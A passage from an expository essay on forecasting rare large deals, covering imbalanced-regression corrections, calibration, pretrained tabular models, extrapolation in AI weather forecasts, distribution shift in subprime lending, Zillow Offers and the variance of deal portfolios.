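Puetz and colleagues also tested six corrective methods. To compare across tasks, they divided each balanced error by that of always forecasting the median. Averaged over the nine tasks, the uncorrected network scored 0.216, where lower is better. Four methods improved on this:

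- UVote, which trains several predictors and relies on the ones that are most certain, scored 0.173.
- Label-distribution smoothing, which gives rare values more weight, scored 0.200.
- SQInv, a simpler weighting, scored 0.208.
- Focal-L1, which gives more weight to examples with large errors, scored 0.214.

Two methods that reshape the network's internal representation of its inputs did worse than no correction, at 0.234 and 0.331. Only UVote's improvement was clearly larger than the uncertainty from repeated runs. But on PM10, smoothing did best by far. It reduced the balanced error by 31%, to about 168, but made predictions of common readings less accurate.

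Results also varied more from run to run where data were scarce. The rank correlation between the number of cases in an interval and the spread of its error over the ten runs ranged from −0.57 to −0.95 across the tasks. The best corrective methods showed the same pattern, even where they reduced the average error. If deal models behave similarly, a firm could retrain on identical data and get noticeably different forecasts for its largest deals. Averaging several runs would remove much of this variation, but not the uncertainty from having so few large deals.

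Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression*. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs and then slightly altered its weights. The error rose much faster for rare ages than for the dataset as a whole. Few training examples had constrained the weights for those ages, so small differences in training could affect those estimates more.

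### Giving rare examples more weight

Reweighting multiplies each example's error by a weight before averaging. Liu and colleagues show that the right weight for balanced error is the share a range of values should have, divided by its share of the training data. If 2% of deals are large and the firm wants them to count for half, each large deal gets a weight of 25 and each of the others gets 0.51. The fit then depends heavily on a few results. In a dataset of 1,000 deals, an average with these weights is about as precise as a plain average of 78 deals, if large deals vary as much as the others. SQInv is milder because it uses the square root of rarity, so a value that is 100 times rarer gets only ten times the weight.

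Label-distribution smoothing counts nearby values when measuring how rare a value is, before the modeller sets the weights. If a firm has sold several contracts at $2 million and $2.2 million but only one at $2.1 million, smoothing keeps that last price from being treated as unusual. Balanced MSE changes the loss function instead, so that a model trained on skewed data learns the forecasts that would be best if all values were equally common.

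Alahyari (2025), in *More Data or Better Algorithms*, compared these methods on two sets of photographs, one with 191,500 training photographs and the other with 12,200. The task was again to predict age. The figures are average errors in years. Common ages are those with more than 100 training photographs each, and rare ages are those with fewer than 20. The row for Balanced MSE shows one of the three variants tested.

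| Method | Larger set, common ages | Larger set, rare ages | Smaller set, common ages | Smaller set, rare ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.44 | 18.21 | 6.88 | 12.38 |
| Reweighting (SQInv) | 7.39 | 14.03 | 7.22 | 10.47 |
| Label-distribution smoothing | 7.20 | 15.64 | 7.42 | 10.98 |
| Balanced MSE | 8.35 | 15.15 | 7.15 | 10.86 |

On the smaller set, every method improved the estimates for rare ages by 1.4 to 1.9 years and worsened those for common ages by 0.3 to 0.5 years. On the larger set, smoothing improved both, which suggests that ordinary training had not extracted everything useful from the data. Results at rare values vary considerably between runs, so small differences between the methods mean little.

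Balanced MSE can make forecasts especially inaccurate when the features explain little. In the earlier example with normally distributed outcomes, the best forecast if all outcomes were equally common is four times the calibrated forecast. On the deals the firm actually gets, forecasts that extreme are less accurate than forecasting the average every time.

Reweighting is easier to justify when a model is too rigid. A straight line that can't fit both small and large deals must fit one of them badly, and the weights determine which. Even then, a more flexible model is often better if there are enough large deals to fit it.

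*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model predicts a variance for each deal, the usual loss function divides each example's pull on the forecast by that variance. A miss of 10 with a predicted variance of 100 then pulls a tenth as hard as a miss of 1 with a variance of 1. The model can therefore reduce its loss by predicting a high variance for rare cases instead of forecasting them better. To counter this, the paper gives more weight to examples with high predicted variance. If those outcomes really are noisier, though, the lower weight was appropriate.

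### Resampling and synthetic examples

Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss function. Oversampling repeats rare examples, undersampling discards common ones, and synthetic methods generate new examples that resemble the rare ones. Shahbazi, Mohammadi and Afsharchi (2026), in *Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing*, warn that adding examples can introduce noise or encourage overfitting, while discarding them at random can lose useful information.

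Alahyari's own method generates synthetic examples, concentrating on values that are rare or that the model predicts badly. On the larger set of photographs, it reduced the error at rare ages from 18.21 to 9.83 years and slightly improved predictions for common ages. On the smaller set, the error at rare ages fell only from 12.38 to 10.53 years. Alahyari concludes that the generator needs enough real data to learn from, and a firm with 20 large deals probably has too few.

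The same paper includes a test on California house prices, which is closer to deals. Without correction, the mean squared error was 0.667 for homes at rare prices and 0.194 for those at common prices. Adding synthetic examples reduced these errors to 0.594 and 0.141. Predicting the average price of the rare-price homes for each of them would have given a smaller squared error than the model did, with or without synthetic examples. That comparison is harsh, since nobody knows before a sale which homes will sell at rare prices, but it shows how much error remained.

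In *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026) compared resampling with lowering the threshold for yes-or-no predictions. They used TabPFN-2.5, one of the models pretrained on artificial tables, and 11 datasets in which they set the rare class to between 5% and 30% of the training examples. The threshold method predicts the rare class whenever the model's score for that class exceeds the class's share of the training data, instead of 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

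| Correction | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse-predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Lower threshold | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Downsampling | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Synthetic examples | 69.1% | 40.7% |
| Oversampling | 62.1% | 25.9% |

McDowell and colleagues suggest that oversampling backfired because the model fit the repeated examples as a spike in the data. They generated their synthetic examples with a related model that used the same data, so the examples added no new information.

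They describe the downside of lowering the threshold as slight. But if the worse-predicted class was always the rare one, their averages imply that accuracy on the common class fell from about 97% to 86%. If those averages held for 1,000 prospects, of whom 100 would buy, lowering the threshold would find 28 more buyers but also flag 105 more people who wouldn't buy. This is worthwhile only if finding a buyer is worth more than the cost of about four wasted calls.

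Logit adjustment subtracts the logit of the rare class's base rate from the logit of each score, where the logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). When there are two classes and the modeller makes the adjustment after training, the adjusted score exceeds 50% exactly when the original score exceeds the base rate. The adjustment therefore leads to the same decisions as lowering the threshold to the base rate, with the same benefits and drawbacks.

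### Distorted probabilities

Rebalancing can help a firm choose which deals to pursue, but it makes the scores overstate the probability of the rare outcome. If 10% of loans default, giving both outcomes equal weight multiplies the odds of default by nine. A 10% chance becomes 50%, and a 30% chance becomes 79%. For 1,000 loans that each have a 10% chance of default, a lender who read the rebalanced scores as probabilities would expect 500 defaults instead of 100. Reweighting, resampling and logit adjustment all have this effect when they make the classes equal, but lowering the decision threshold doesn't, because it leaves the scores unchanged.

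Supporters of rebalancing can reply that the scores are easy to correct. If the only distortion is in the odds, dividing them by nine restores the original probabilities. Baesens and colleagues mention two more general methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into observed frequencies, while isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Both need data with the natural mix of outcomes, including enough of the rare ones. With only 100 loans and a 10% default rate, even the estimate of the overall default rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

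Recalibration works, but if rebalancing didn't change how the model ranks deals, correcting the probabilities only undoes it. The same is true of amounts. In the normal example, recalibrating the stretched forecasts returns the original ones. Any lasting gain must come from better ranking or, with downsampling, from less computation. A firm that only wants to act on more of the rare cases can keep its calibrated scores and set the threshold by the cost of each kind of mistake. If missing a buyer costs nine times as much as a wasted call, the right threshold is 10%, whatever the base rate.

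### Pretrained models and rare defaults

Pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN use information from outside the firm's own data. They take the firm's past deals as examples and predict new ones without further training, which could help where those deals alone provide too little data to train a reliable model.

Baesens and colleagues tested this by deleting defaults from six large loan datasets to lower the default rate from 15% to 0.25%. At the lower rate, a dataset with 30,000 repaid loans contains about 75 defaults. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

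| Model | AUC at 15% defaults | AUC at 0.25% defaults |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | 0.783 | 0.718 |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 0.778 | 0.715 |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.770 | 0.683 |
| Logistic regression | 0.716 | 0.689 |

The pretrained models kept more of their accuracy, and CatBoost ended up below logistic regression. So part of CatBoost's loss of accuracy at low default rates came from the model rather than the data. But the shortage of defaults reduced even TabPFN-3's accuracy by more than its advantage over CatBoost. The experiment did not tune CatBoost, and tuning might have narrowed the gap. Portfolios where defaults are naturally rare may also differ from ones with most of their defaults deleted.

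The advantage was larger when predicting loss amounts from small samples. With 130 defaulted loans, TabPFN-3 explained 45% of the variance in the share of the loan lost, compared with 33% for CatBoost and 17% for linear regression. Baesens and colleagues leave open why pretraining helps. It may act as a well-chosen penalty, tuned on many artificial tables instead of one small real one.

Studies disagree about whether these models neglect rare classes. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) reports a significant bias toward common classes, but *MultiTab* (2025) finds that TabPFN does better relative to another neural network when classes are less balanced. The studies made different comparisons, and the first relied on measures that depend on the classification threshold. TabPFN v2 was also competitive in that study when measured by AUC, which does not depend on a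 threshold.

McDowell and colleagues also found that TabPFN-2.5 gave rare classes too low a probability after training on imbalanced data. However, their test sets contained equal numbers of both classes, so even a model that had correctly learned a 10% base rate would have looked biased against the rare class.

The loan comparison is better evidence of bias because its main tests kept each dataset's own default rate. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points against an average default rate of about 22%. CatBoost predicted too many, by an average of 1.3 points, and logistic regression was almost exactly right. A lender choosing which applicants to reject might still prefer TabPFN-3 because it ranks them better, but should recalibrate its scores before using them to set prices or reserves.

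## Deals unlike the past and conditions that change

Recalibrating scores on past loans works only if future loans behave like past ones. They may behave differently if the bank enters a new market, the economy changes or borrowers learn how the scoring works. A difference between a model's training data and the deals it has to forecast is called distribution shift.

The probability of a deal with features X and outcome Y is the product of two factors:

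P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which deals come in, and P(Y | X) describes how deals with given features turn out. If a firm that has only sold to small clients starts bidding for large ones, P(X) changes. The model then has to extrapolate, or forecast from feature values outside the range of its training data. If a recession begins, P(Y | X) changes, and loan applicants default more often than applicants with the same features did last year.

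Training data can also mislead when neither factor changes, because of the selective labels problem. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only the people it accepted.

### What models forecast outside their data

Suppose a software firm charges each client $10,000 times the square root of the client's number of staff. Its six past clients had 25, 36, 49, 64, 81 and 100 staff, so they paid $50,000, $60,000 and so on up to $100,000. The firm now wants a model to forecast the price for a client with 400 staff. The pricing rule gives $200,000, but the model's only data are the six past contracts.

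| Model | Largest miss on the six contracts | Forecast for 400 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with two contracts in each final group | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| Straight line fitted by squared error | $2,400 | $300,000 |
| Neural network that joins the six points with straight segments | $0 | $258,000 |

A decision tree forecasts a new deal's outcome as the average outcome of the training deals in the same final group. It puts the 400-person client in the group with the clients of 81 and 100 staff, and it would put a client with 40,000 staff there too. Gradient boosting has the same limit because it adds up many trees, and each tree's output stays constant beyond its last split.

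The straight line keeps rising at the average rate of the six contracts, which is too steep for large clients. The network in the table uses ReLU units, a common type that makes its forecasts a series of straight segments. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the forecasts of a simple ReLU network quickly become linear outside the training range. Networks built from S-shaped tanh units level off to a constant, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), so they would behave more like the tree.

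These forecasts differ by up to $205,000, although all three models fit the past contracts well. Forecasts outside the range of the data depend mostly on the type of model. If the firm had charged a flat $1,000 per member of staff, the straight line would have been exactly right at any size, and the tree's forecast would have been about $310,000 too low.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly. The true relationship must consist of straight pieces, and every bend in it must lie inside the training range. A network can represent a sawtooth curve with 50 teeth, but training it on three teeth doesn't teach it the other 47. Similarly, a model trained on six contracts with small clients can't learn about a discount that starts at 250 staff.

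The miss on the 400-person client is learning error, because the number of staff fully determines the price. But no fitting method could reliably remove it, since many price rules match the six contracts equally well. To remove it, someone would have to look up the price list or sell to some larger clients.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is useful for studying extrapolation because forecasters have an alternative to learning from past cases. Physics-based models use equations for motion and heat to calculate how the atmosphere will change, and those equations still hold in weather that nobody has recorded.

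*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A temperature or wind speed counted as a record if it went beyond every value for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied nearly all of the training data. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Each point on the map counts separately, so one heatwave can produce many records.

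Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models did better on wind. But for record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old maximum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem extrapolating.

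However, a calibrated model can show much the same pattern without extrapolating. In the earlier example with normally distributed outcomes, forecasts fall short by three-quarters of the outcome on average, so the gap also grows linearly with the outcome. The AI models minimise squared or absolute error, which pulls their forecasts toward the middle. HRES forecasts don't have this pull because each one is a single possible course of the weather.

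Zhang and colleagues were aware of this problem, so they also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES still did better. But a follow-up that Zhang co-wrote is more cautious. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES and three AI models on the weather of 2022. These are the results for heat records, over lead times from one to ten days:

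| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES correctly forecast about 53 and raised about 99 false alarms, while Aurora forecast 27 and raised 11. HRES looks better if one examines only the days when records were set, because those days exclude false alarms. On a measure that usually penalises false alarms more than misses, the AI models did better at longer lead times. Biegert and colleagues also estimated how much information each forecast contained, regardless of any tendency to run high or low. The models were roughly equal, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. The rankings therefore disagreed mostly because some models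 forecast extremes more readily than others.

Comparing whole distributions avoids comparing an average with a single possible outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts for 2022 with those of two newer AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, which produce dozens of possible forecasts at a time. Three days ahead, the AI models' squared error in the probability of a heat record was 24% and 21% lower than that of the physics-based forecasts. Depending on the lead time, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, while between 9% and 21% were hotter than all of an AI model's forecasts.

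A simple statistical adjustment, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the share of records the physics-based model missed completely to between 9% and 16%. Even after this adjustment, the AI models gave better probabilities.

The result also depends on which data one treats as the truth. The two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 795,818 and 622,799 heat records, but only 317,268 appear in both. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen clearly beat the physics-based forecasts when scored against the first reconstruction, but the results were mixed against the second. At 5,778 weather stations, their error on records was 7% to 19% lower than the physics-based forecasts'.

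Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and they say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. Still, *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes that AI forecasts generally fail beyond historical extremes, and together the two studies are good evidence against a hard cap at the old record. Forecasting a local record may also require less extrapolation than it seems to, because a temperature that has never occurred in London may be ordinary in Madrid.

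### Training without the strongest storms

A cleaner test is to remove extreme cases from the training data and see how the forecasts change. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with an AI weather model called FourCastNet. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so they discarded every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and, roughly, all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest classes.

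For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data and on data missing the same number of randomly chosen samples without strong cyclones. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The versions with strong cyclones in their training data forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In the versions trained without them, forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

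The missing examples caused the extra error, a fault in the data. Regression toward the mean can't explain the difference, because all the versions had the same inputs and error measure. The smaller quantity of data can't explain it either, since the randomly reduced version did about as well as the full one. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the fault, because all versions were about equally accurate on global weather and weaker cyclones.

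Sun and colleagues then removed strong cyclones from only one ocean at a time, and found that the model learned something useful from strong cyclones in other oceans. A version trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast that all 13 storms tested there would intensify, and many of its forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. On three of those storms, it did about as well as the version trained on the full data.

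Storms outside the tropics did not help in this way. The training data always included some with pressures as low as those of Category 5 cyclones, but these storms draw their energy from a different process and have different wind patterns. The training data needed to include storms that worked the same way, not just storms with similar pressures.

Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 fits this explanation. It was about twice the highest amount for the region in the training data, but two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The review reports an explanation based on similar events in other regions.

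FourCastNet is an early model, and Sun and colleagues chose it partly because it needed little compute to train. Later systems may extrapolate better. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training of a model that generates rainfall. The model still produced storms in the range it had not been trained on. However, it was given each storm's initial rainfall and told to generate an extreme storm. The test therefore shows that the model can produce such storms, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model can forecast when they will happen.

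A model can underestimate extremes even when its training data includes strong storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. FGN predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 storms more accurately than the physics-based forecasts did, but it underestimated their strongest winds.

### How far the weather results apply to deals

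Experience with one kind of deal could likewise help a firm forecast some new kinds but not others. A company's first $2 million contract in Germany may go much like its $2 million contracts in France if similar committees choose the supplier. Its experience with large private clients may be little help with a government tender of the same size, just as data on strong storms outside the tropics didn't help forecast cyclones. Judging whether two kinds of deal work the same way takes knowledge of the business, which the weather experiments can't provide.

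In other respects, deals are harder to forecast than the weather. The weather models were trained on decades of global data, while a firm may have 20 large contracts on file. Firms also have no counterpart to the physics-based model, except where they know the rule in advance, as with a price list or a loan's repayment schedule. The weather experiments test only one kind of failure, because the laws of physics were the same in training and in use. Forecasts don't affect the weather either, whereas lenders and borrowers change their behaviour when a score decides who gets money.

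### How selling loans changed what lenders checked

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders sold many of their mortgages to investors in bundles, a practice called securitisation. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines how this affected forecasts of default, using securitised subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006.

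Investors received a few standard facts about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to find out more. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, an account of the research, gives examples such as the borrower's job security and any large upcoming expenses. A lender that expects to sell the loan gains much less from asking, and has an incentive to approve loans that look good on the reported facts even if everything else about the borrower is discouraging.

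Rajan and colleagues found that as securitisation grew, lenders came to set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors, and those rates became worse predictors of default. A default model fitted to loans from the period of low securitisation predicted too few defaults in the period of high securitisation, systematically underestimating them among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered more.

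This can happen without any change in the recorded features. Suppose that 100 applicants have the same credit score and want the same kind of loan. Eighty have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, while the other 20 have insecure jobs and a 30% chance. A loan officer who asks about jobs lends only to the first 80, so the recorded default rate is 5%. When the bank starts selling its loans, the officer stops asking and lends to all 100. The default rate rises to 10%, but the model still forecasts 5%.

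The model was right about the old loans, and the new ones have no unusual features, so a check for unfamiliar deals would flag none of them. As with the mispriced loans earlier, average squared error would rise only slightly, by less than 3%, yet the bank would have twice as many defaults as it had planned for.

Rajan and colleagues describe the failure as a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in past data can break down when new policies or incentives change how people behave. This explanation fits the evidence on subprime loans well, but it can't account for every such failure, since mortgage default models have also failed in periods with almost no private securitisation.

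### How quickly a model can catch up

A model can adapt to a changed relationship once it has enough outcomes from after the change. Suppose a firm closes 50 deals a month and retrains its model on the last three years of deals, as Oracle's sales software does. Six months ago, a new competitor reduced the firm's win rate from 30% to 20%. Five-sixths of the training data come from before the drop, so a model that ignores the date will forecast a win rate of about 28%.

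Using only the last six months would bring the forecast close to 20%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points from 300 deals. For the overall rate, the more recent data are worth the smaller sample, but they contain only one example of a type of deal that the firm closes twice a year. Firms therefore have to choose between old data and scarce data, which is hardest for rare deals. One compromise is to estimate the overall change from recent deals and the differences between types of deal from the longer record. This works if the change affected all types similarly.

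Lenders have to wait longer to see the effects of a change. If most defaults occur in the second year of a loan, a bank that relaxes its checks today will have little evidence of the result for a year or more, and until then retraining its model can't help much. But the bank already knows that its loan officers have stopped asking applicants about their jobs, and it could act on that before anyone defaults.

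### Outcomes that nobody observed

The loan example also contains a selective labels problem, which existed before the bank sold any loans. The model's 5% estimate came from borrowers who had passed the officer's check, so it was correct for them but too low for applicants as a whole. If the bank had replaced the officer with the model to save money, defaults would have exceeded the estimate, as they did after securitisation.

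The records can't show how large that surprise will be. Of the 80 borrowers who passed the check, four defaulted, a rate of 5%. The 20 refused applicants might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the default rate for all 100 applicants could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. More data of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range, because the new records would also leave out everyone the officer refused.

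The bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. With 200 such loans of $10,000 each, a 30% default rate and a 40% loss on each default, the defaults would cost about $240,000, before counting the interest on the other loans. The bank could then estimate the default rate among refused applicants with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Recording the officer's reasons for each refusal would be cheaper and would help a model learn the rule, but it wouldn't show whether the rule was right.

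Mistaken refusals are especially persistent because they produce no data that would reveal the mistake. A bank's records show when a borrower it accepted defaults, so its model can learn from the error, but they don't show whether a borrower it refused would have repaid. Suppose a firm bids for five contracts of a new type and loses all five, which happens about one time in six if the true chance of winning is 30%. If the firm then stops bidding because its model recommends against such contracts, it will never get the data that could correct the model. Such a run of bad luck matters little for common types of deal, but the firm may never try a rare type again.

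The problem is milder when outsiders can observe the outcome. An investor who turns down a startup may read a few years later that it has gone public. But a bank rarely learns what became of a refused applicant, and even if the applicant repays another lender, that loan may have had different terms.

### Zillow Offers

In 2018, the property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold homes. Whether a purchase made money depended on the home's resale price months later. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company had found it too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead.

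In the third quarter of that year, the company bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It took a write-down of about $304 million for the quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. These were presumably homes it had agreed to buy earlier, since it had already stopped signing new purchase contracts.

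The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company planned to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 per home. On that basis, the company overpaid by roughly 8%. An error of that size would be unremarkable on one house, but it did damage because the company overpaid for thousands of houses at once and underpaid for too few to offset the loss. The write-down compares purchase prices with a newer forecast, not with completed sales, so the final loss could have been larger or smaller.

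Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". If so, the misses were largely unavoidable, and the mistake was buying so many homes based on such uncertain forecasts. But a company has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to admitting that its model was faulty. The figures for one quarter fit both explanations, because forecasts for thousands of homes would be too high if the market turned unforeseeably or if the model assumed that recent price rises would continue. Distinguishing between them would require knowing whether other forecasts from the same date, using the same information, had done better.

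The company gave other reasons too. When it paused purchases in October, it blamed a renovation backlog and limited operating capacity. In its quarterly results, it said limited resale capacity had delayed some sales and reduced revenue. Barton also argued that expanding the business would make earnings too volatile, and ZDNet mentions the large amount of capital required. None of these is a forecasting error, but delays make forecasting harder. If unexpected monthly price changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 1%, the standard deviation of the total change is about 1.7% after three months and 2.4% after six.

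Selection by sellers could have added to Zillow's losses even if its forecasts were right on average. Suppose a company's estimates are $20,000 too high for half of all homes and $20,000 too low for the other half, and it offers each owner the estimated value. If owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that, the company buys only the homes it overvalued and overpays by $20,000 for each. Real owners know less about their homes' value, and some will accept a low offer for a quick sale. The published figures don't show how much selection contributed to the losses. A company can measure the effect by comparing its estimates with resale prices for the homes it bought. It can then lower its offers, though this will also change which owners accept.

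## Why a few large deals account for most of the miss

Zillow's write-down came from modest errors on thousands of homes. When deals differ greatly in size, though, one or two results can push revenue far from the forecast, even if the model's scores are all correct. The sales team described earlier has 95 open deals worth $50,000 each and five worth $2 million each, and the model correctly scores every deal at 30%.

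### The variance of 100 deals

Write vᵢ for the value of deal i and pᵢ for its score. Expected revenue is the sum of each value times its score. If the deals are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others, the variance of revenue is

Var(revenue) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)vᵢ²

A $2 million deal is worth 40 times as much as a $50,000 deal, but it contributes 1,600 times as much variance because the formula squares each value.

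| | 95 small deals | Five large deals | All 100 deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | $4.75 million | $10 million | $14.75 million |
| Expected revenue | $1.43 million | $3 million | $4.43 million |
| Standard deviation | $0.22 million | $2.05 million | $2.06 million |
| Share of the variance | 1.2% | 98.8% | 100% |

The standard deviation is nearly half of the expected revenue, and almost all of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many of the five large deals will close.

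| Large deals won | Probability | Average revenue in that case | Difference from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | $1.4 million | −$3 million |
| 1 | 36.0% | $3.4 million | −$1 million |
| 2 | 30.9% | $5.4 million | +$1 million |
| 3 | 13.2% | $7.4 million | +$3 million |
| 4 or 5 | 3.1% | $9.4 million or more | +$5 million or more |

The forecast falls between the total from winning one large deal and the total from winning two, so the actual total has only about a 1% chance of being within $500,000 of it. Even so, any other forecast would have a larger mean squared error.

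If the team knew in advance how all 95 small deals would end, the standard deviation would fall only from $2.06 million to $2.05 million. Information about the large deals would help far more. If new features let the model separate large deals with a 60% chance of closing from those with a 10% chance, while the average stayed at 30%, the standard deviation would typically fall to about $1.75 million. Spreading the same $14.75 million evenly over 100 deals would reduce it to $0.68 million, but a firm can rarely choose the size of its clients' projects.

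Misses due to chance tend to cancel out over time, but a fault in the model can bias forecasts in the same direction. If the model scored every deal at 40% instead of 30%, the forecast would be $1.48 million too high on average each quarter. That is less than one standard deviation, so the fault couldn't be detected from one quarter's revenue.

A large miss on a single deal doesn't show that its probability was wrong. Forrester's *Stop Asking Salespeople to Estimate Probabilities in Their Forecast Process!* argues that probabilities work for large sets of deals but not for single ones, because a big contract either closes or doesn't. In its example, a $1 million deal with a 40% probability leaves a gap of at least $400,000 in the forecast if it falls through. But leaving the deal out of the forecast would avoid a miss 60% of the time and produce a $1 million miss the other 40%. The deal is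 equally uncertain either way, and a firm that keeps the probability can calculate how far revenue might end up from the forecast.

### When one cause affects many deals

The calculation so far assumes that deals close independently, but a recession or a new competitor can affect many deals at once. Suppose that in one quarter out of four, clients freeze their budgets and each deal has a 12% chance of closing. In the other three, each has a 36% chance. The average over all quarters is still 30%, so that is the correct score for every deal if the model's inputs don't predict the freezes.

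The variance now has an extra term for each pair of deals:

Var(revenue) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)vᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ

The second sum runs over all pairs of deals, and cᵢⱼ is the covariance between the two results. It is positive when the deals tend to succeed or fail together. In this example it is 0.0108 for every pair, equivalent to a correlation of only 0.05. But 100 deals form 4,950 pairs, so even a weak correlation can matter.

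| Portfolio | Standard deviation if deals are independent | Standard deviation with budget freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 95 deals of $50,000 and five of $2 million | $2.06 million | $2.53 million |
| 100 deals of $147,500 | $0.68 million | $1.67 million |

The freezes more than double the standard deviation of the evenly divided portfolio. Dividing the same total value into thousands of smaller deals would hardly reduce the standard deviation, which would never fall below about $1.53 million. In the original portfolio, the freezes raise the chance of losing all five large deals from 17% to 21%.

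The extra spread is unavoidable if nobody can predict a freeze. If the firm could predict one, the model would switch between scores of 12% and 36%, and the standard deviation would return to about $2 million. Assuming that deals are independent is a separate mistake, which the firm can fix. That assumption can make the firm's expected range for total revenue much too narrow even when each score is perfectly calibrated.

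Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, applied the same idea to startups, adapting a method that banks use for loan defaults. For identical companies in one sector, their model amounts to giving each company a hidden number

A = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × ε

Z is a shock that all the companies share, ε is a shock specific to one company, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden numbers of any two companies. Both shocks follow a standard normal distribution. A company becomes an outlier, meaning an exceptionally large success, if A exceeds a threshold set by that company's own chance of success. The correlation therefore changes how often companies succeed together but not how often each one succeeds.

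With 40 investments that each had a 4% chance of becoming an outlier, the expected number of outliers was 1.6 whether or not their outcomes were correlated. The chance of having none was 19.6% when outcomes were independent and 32.4% when they shared a sector factor. The shared factor also raised the chance of having three or more, from 21.5% to 23.1%. Spreading the investments over five sectors reduced the chance of having none to 29.2%, but adding correlations due to location and type of founder raised it to 32.5%.

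Correlation also made it harder to avoid a total failure by choosing better companies. These are the chances that none of 40 investments becomes an outlier:

| Chance of success for each company | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.5% | 54.6% |
| 4% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| 8% | 3.7% | 14.0% |
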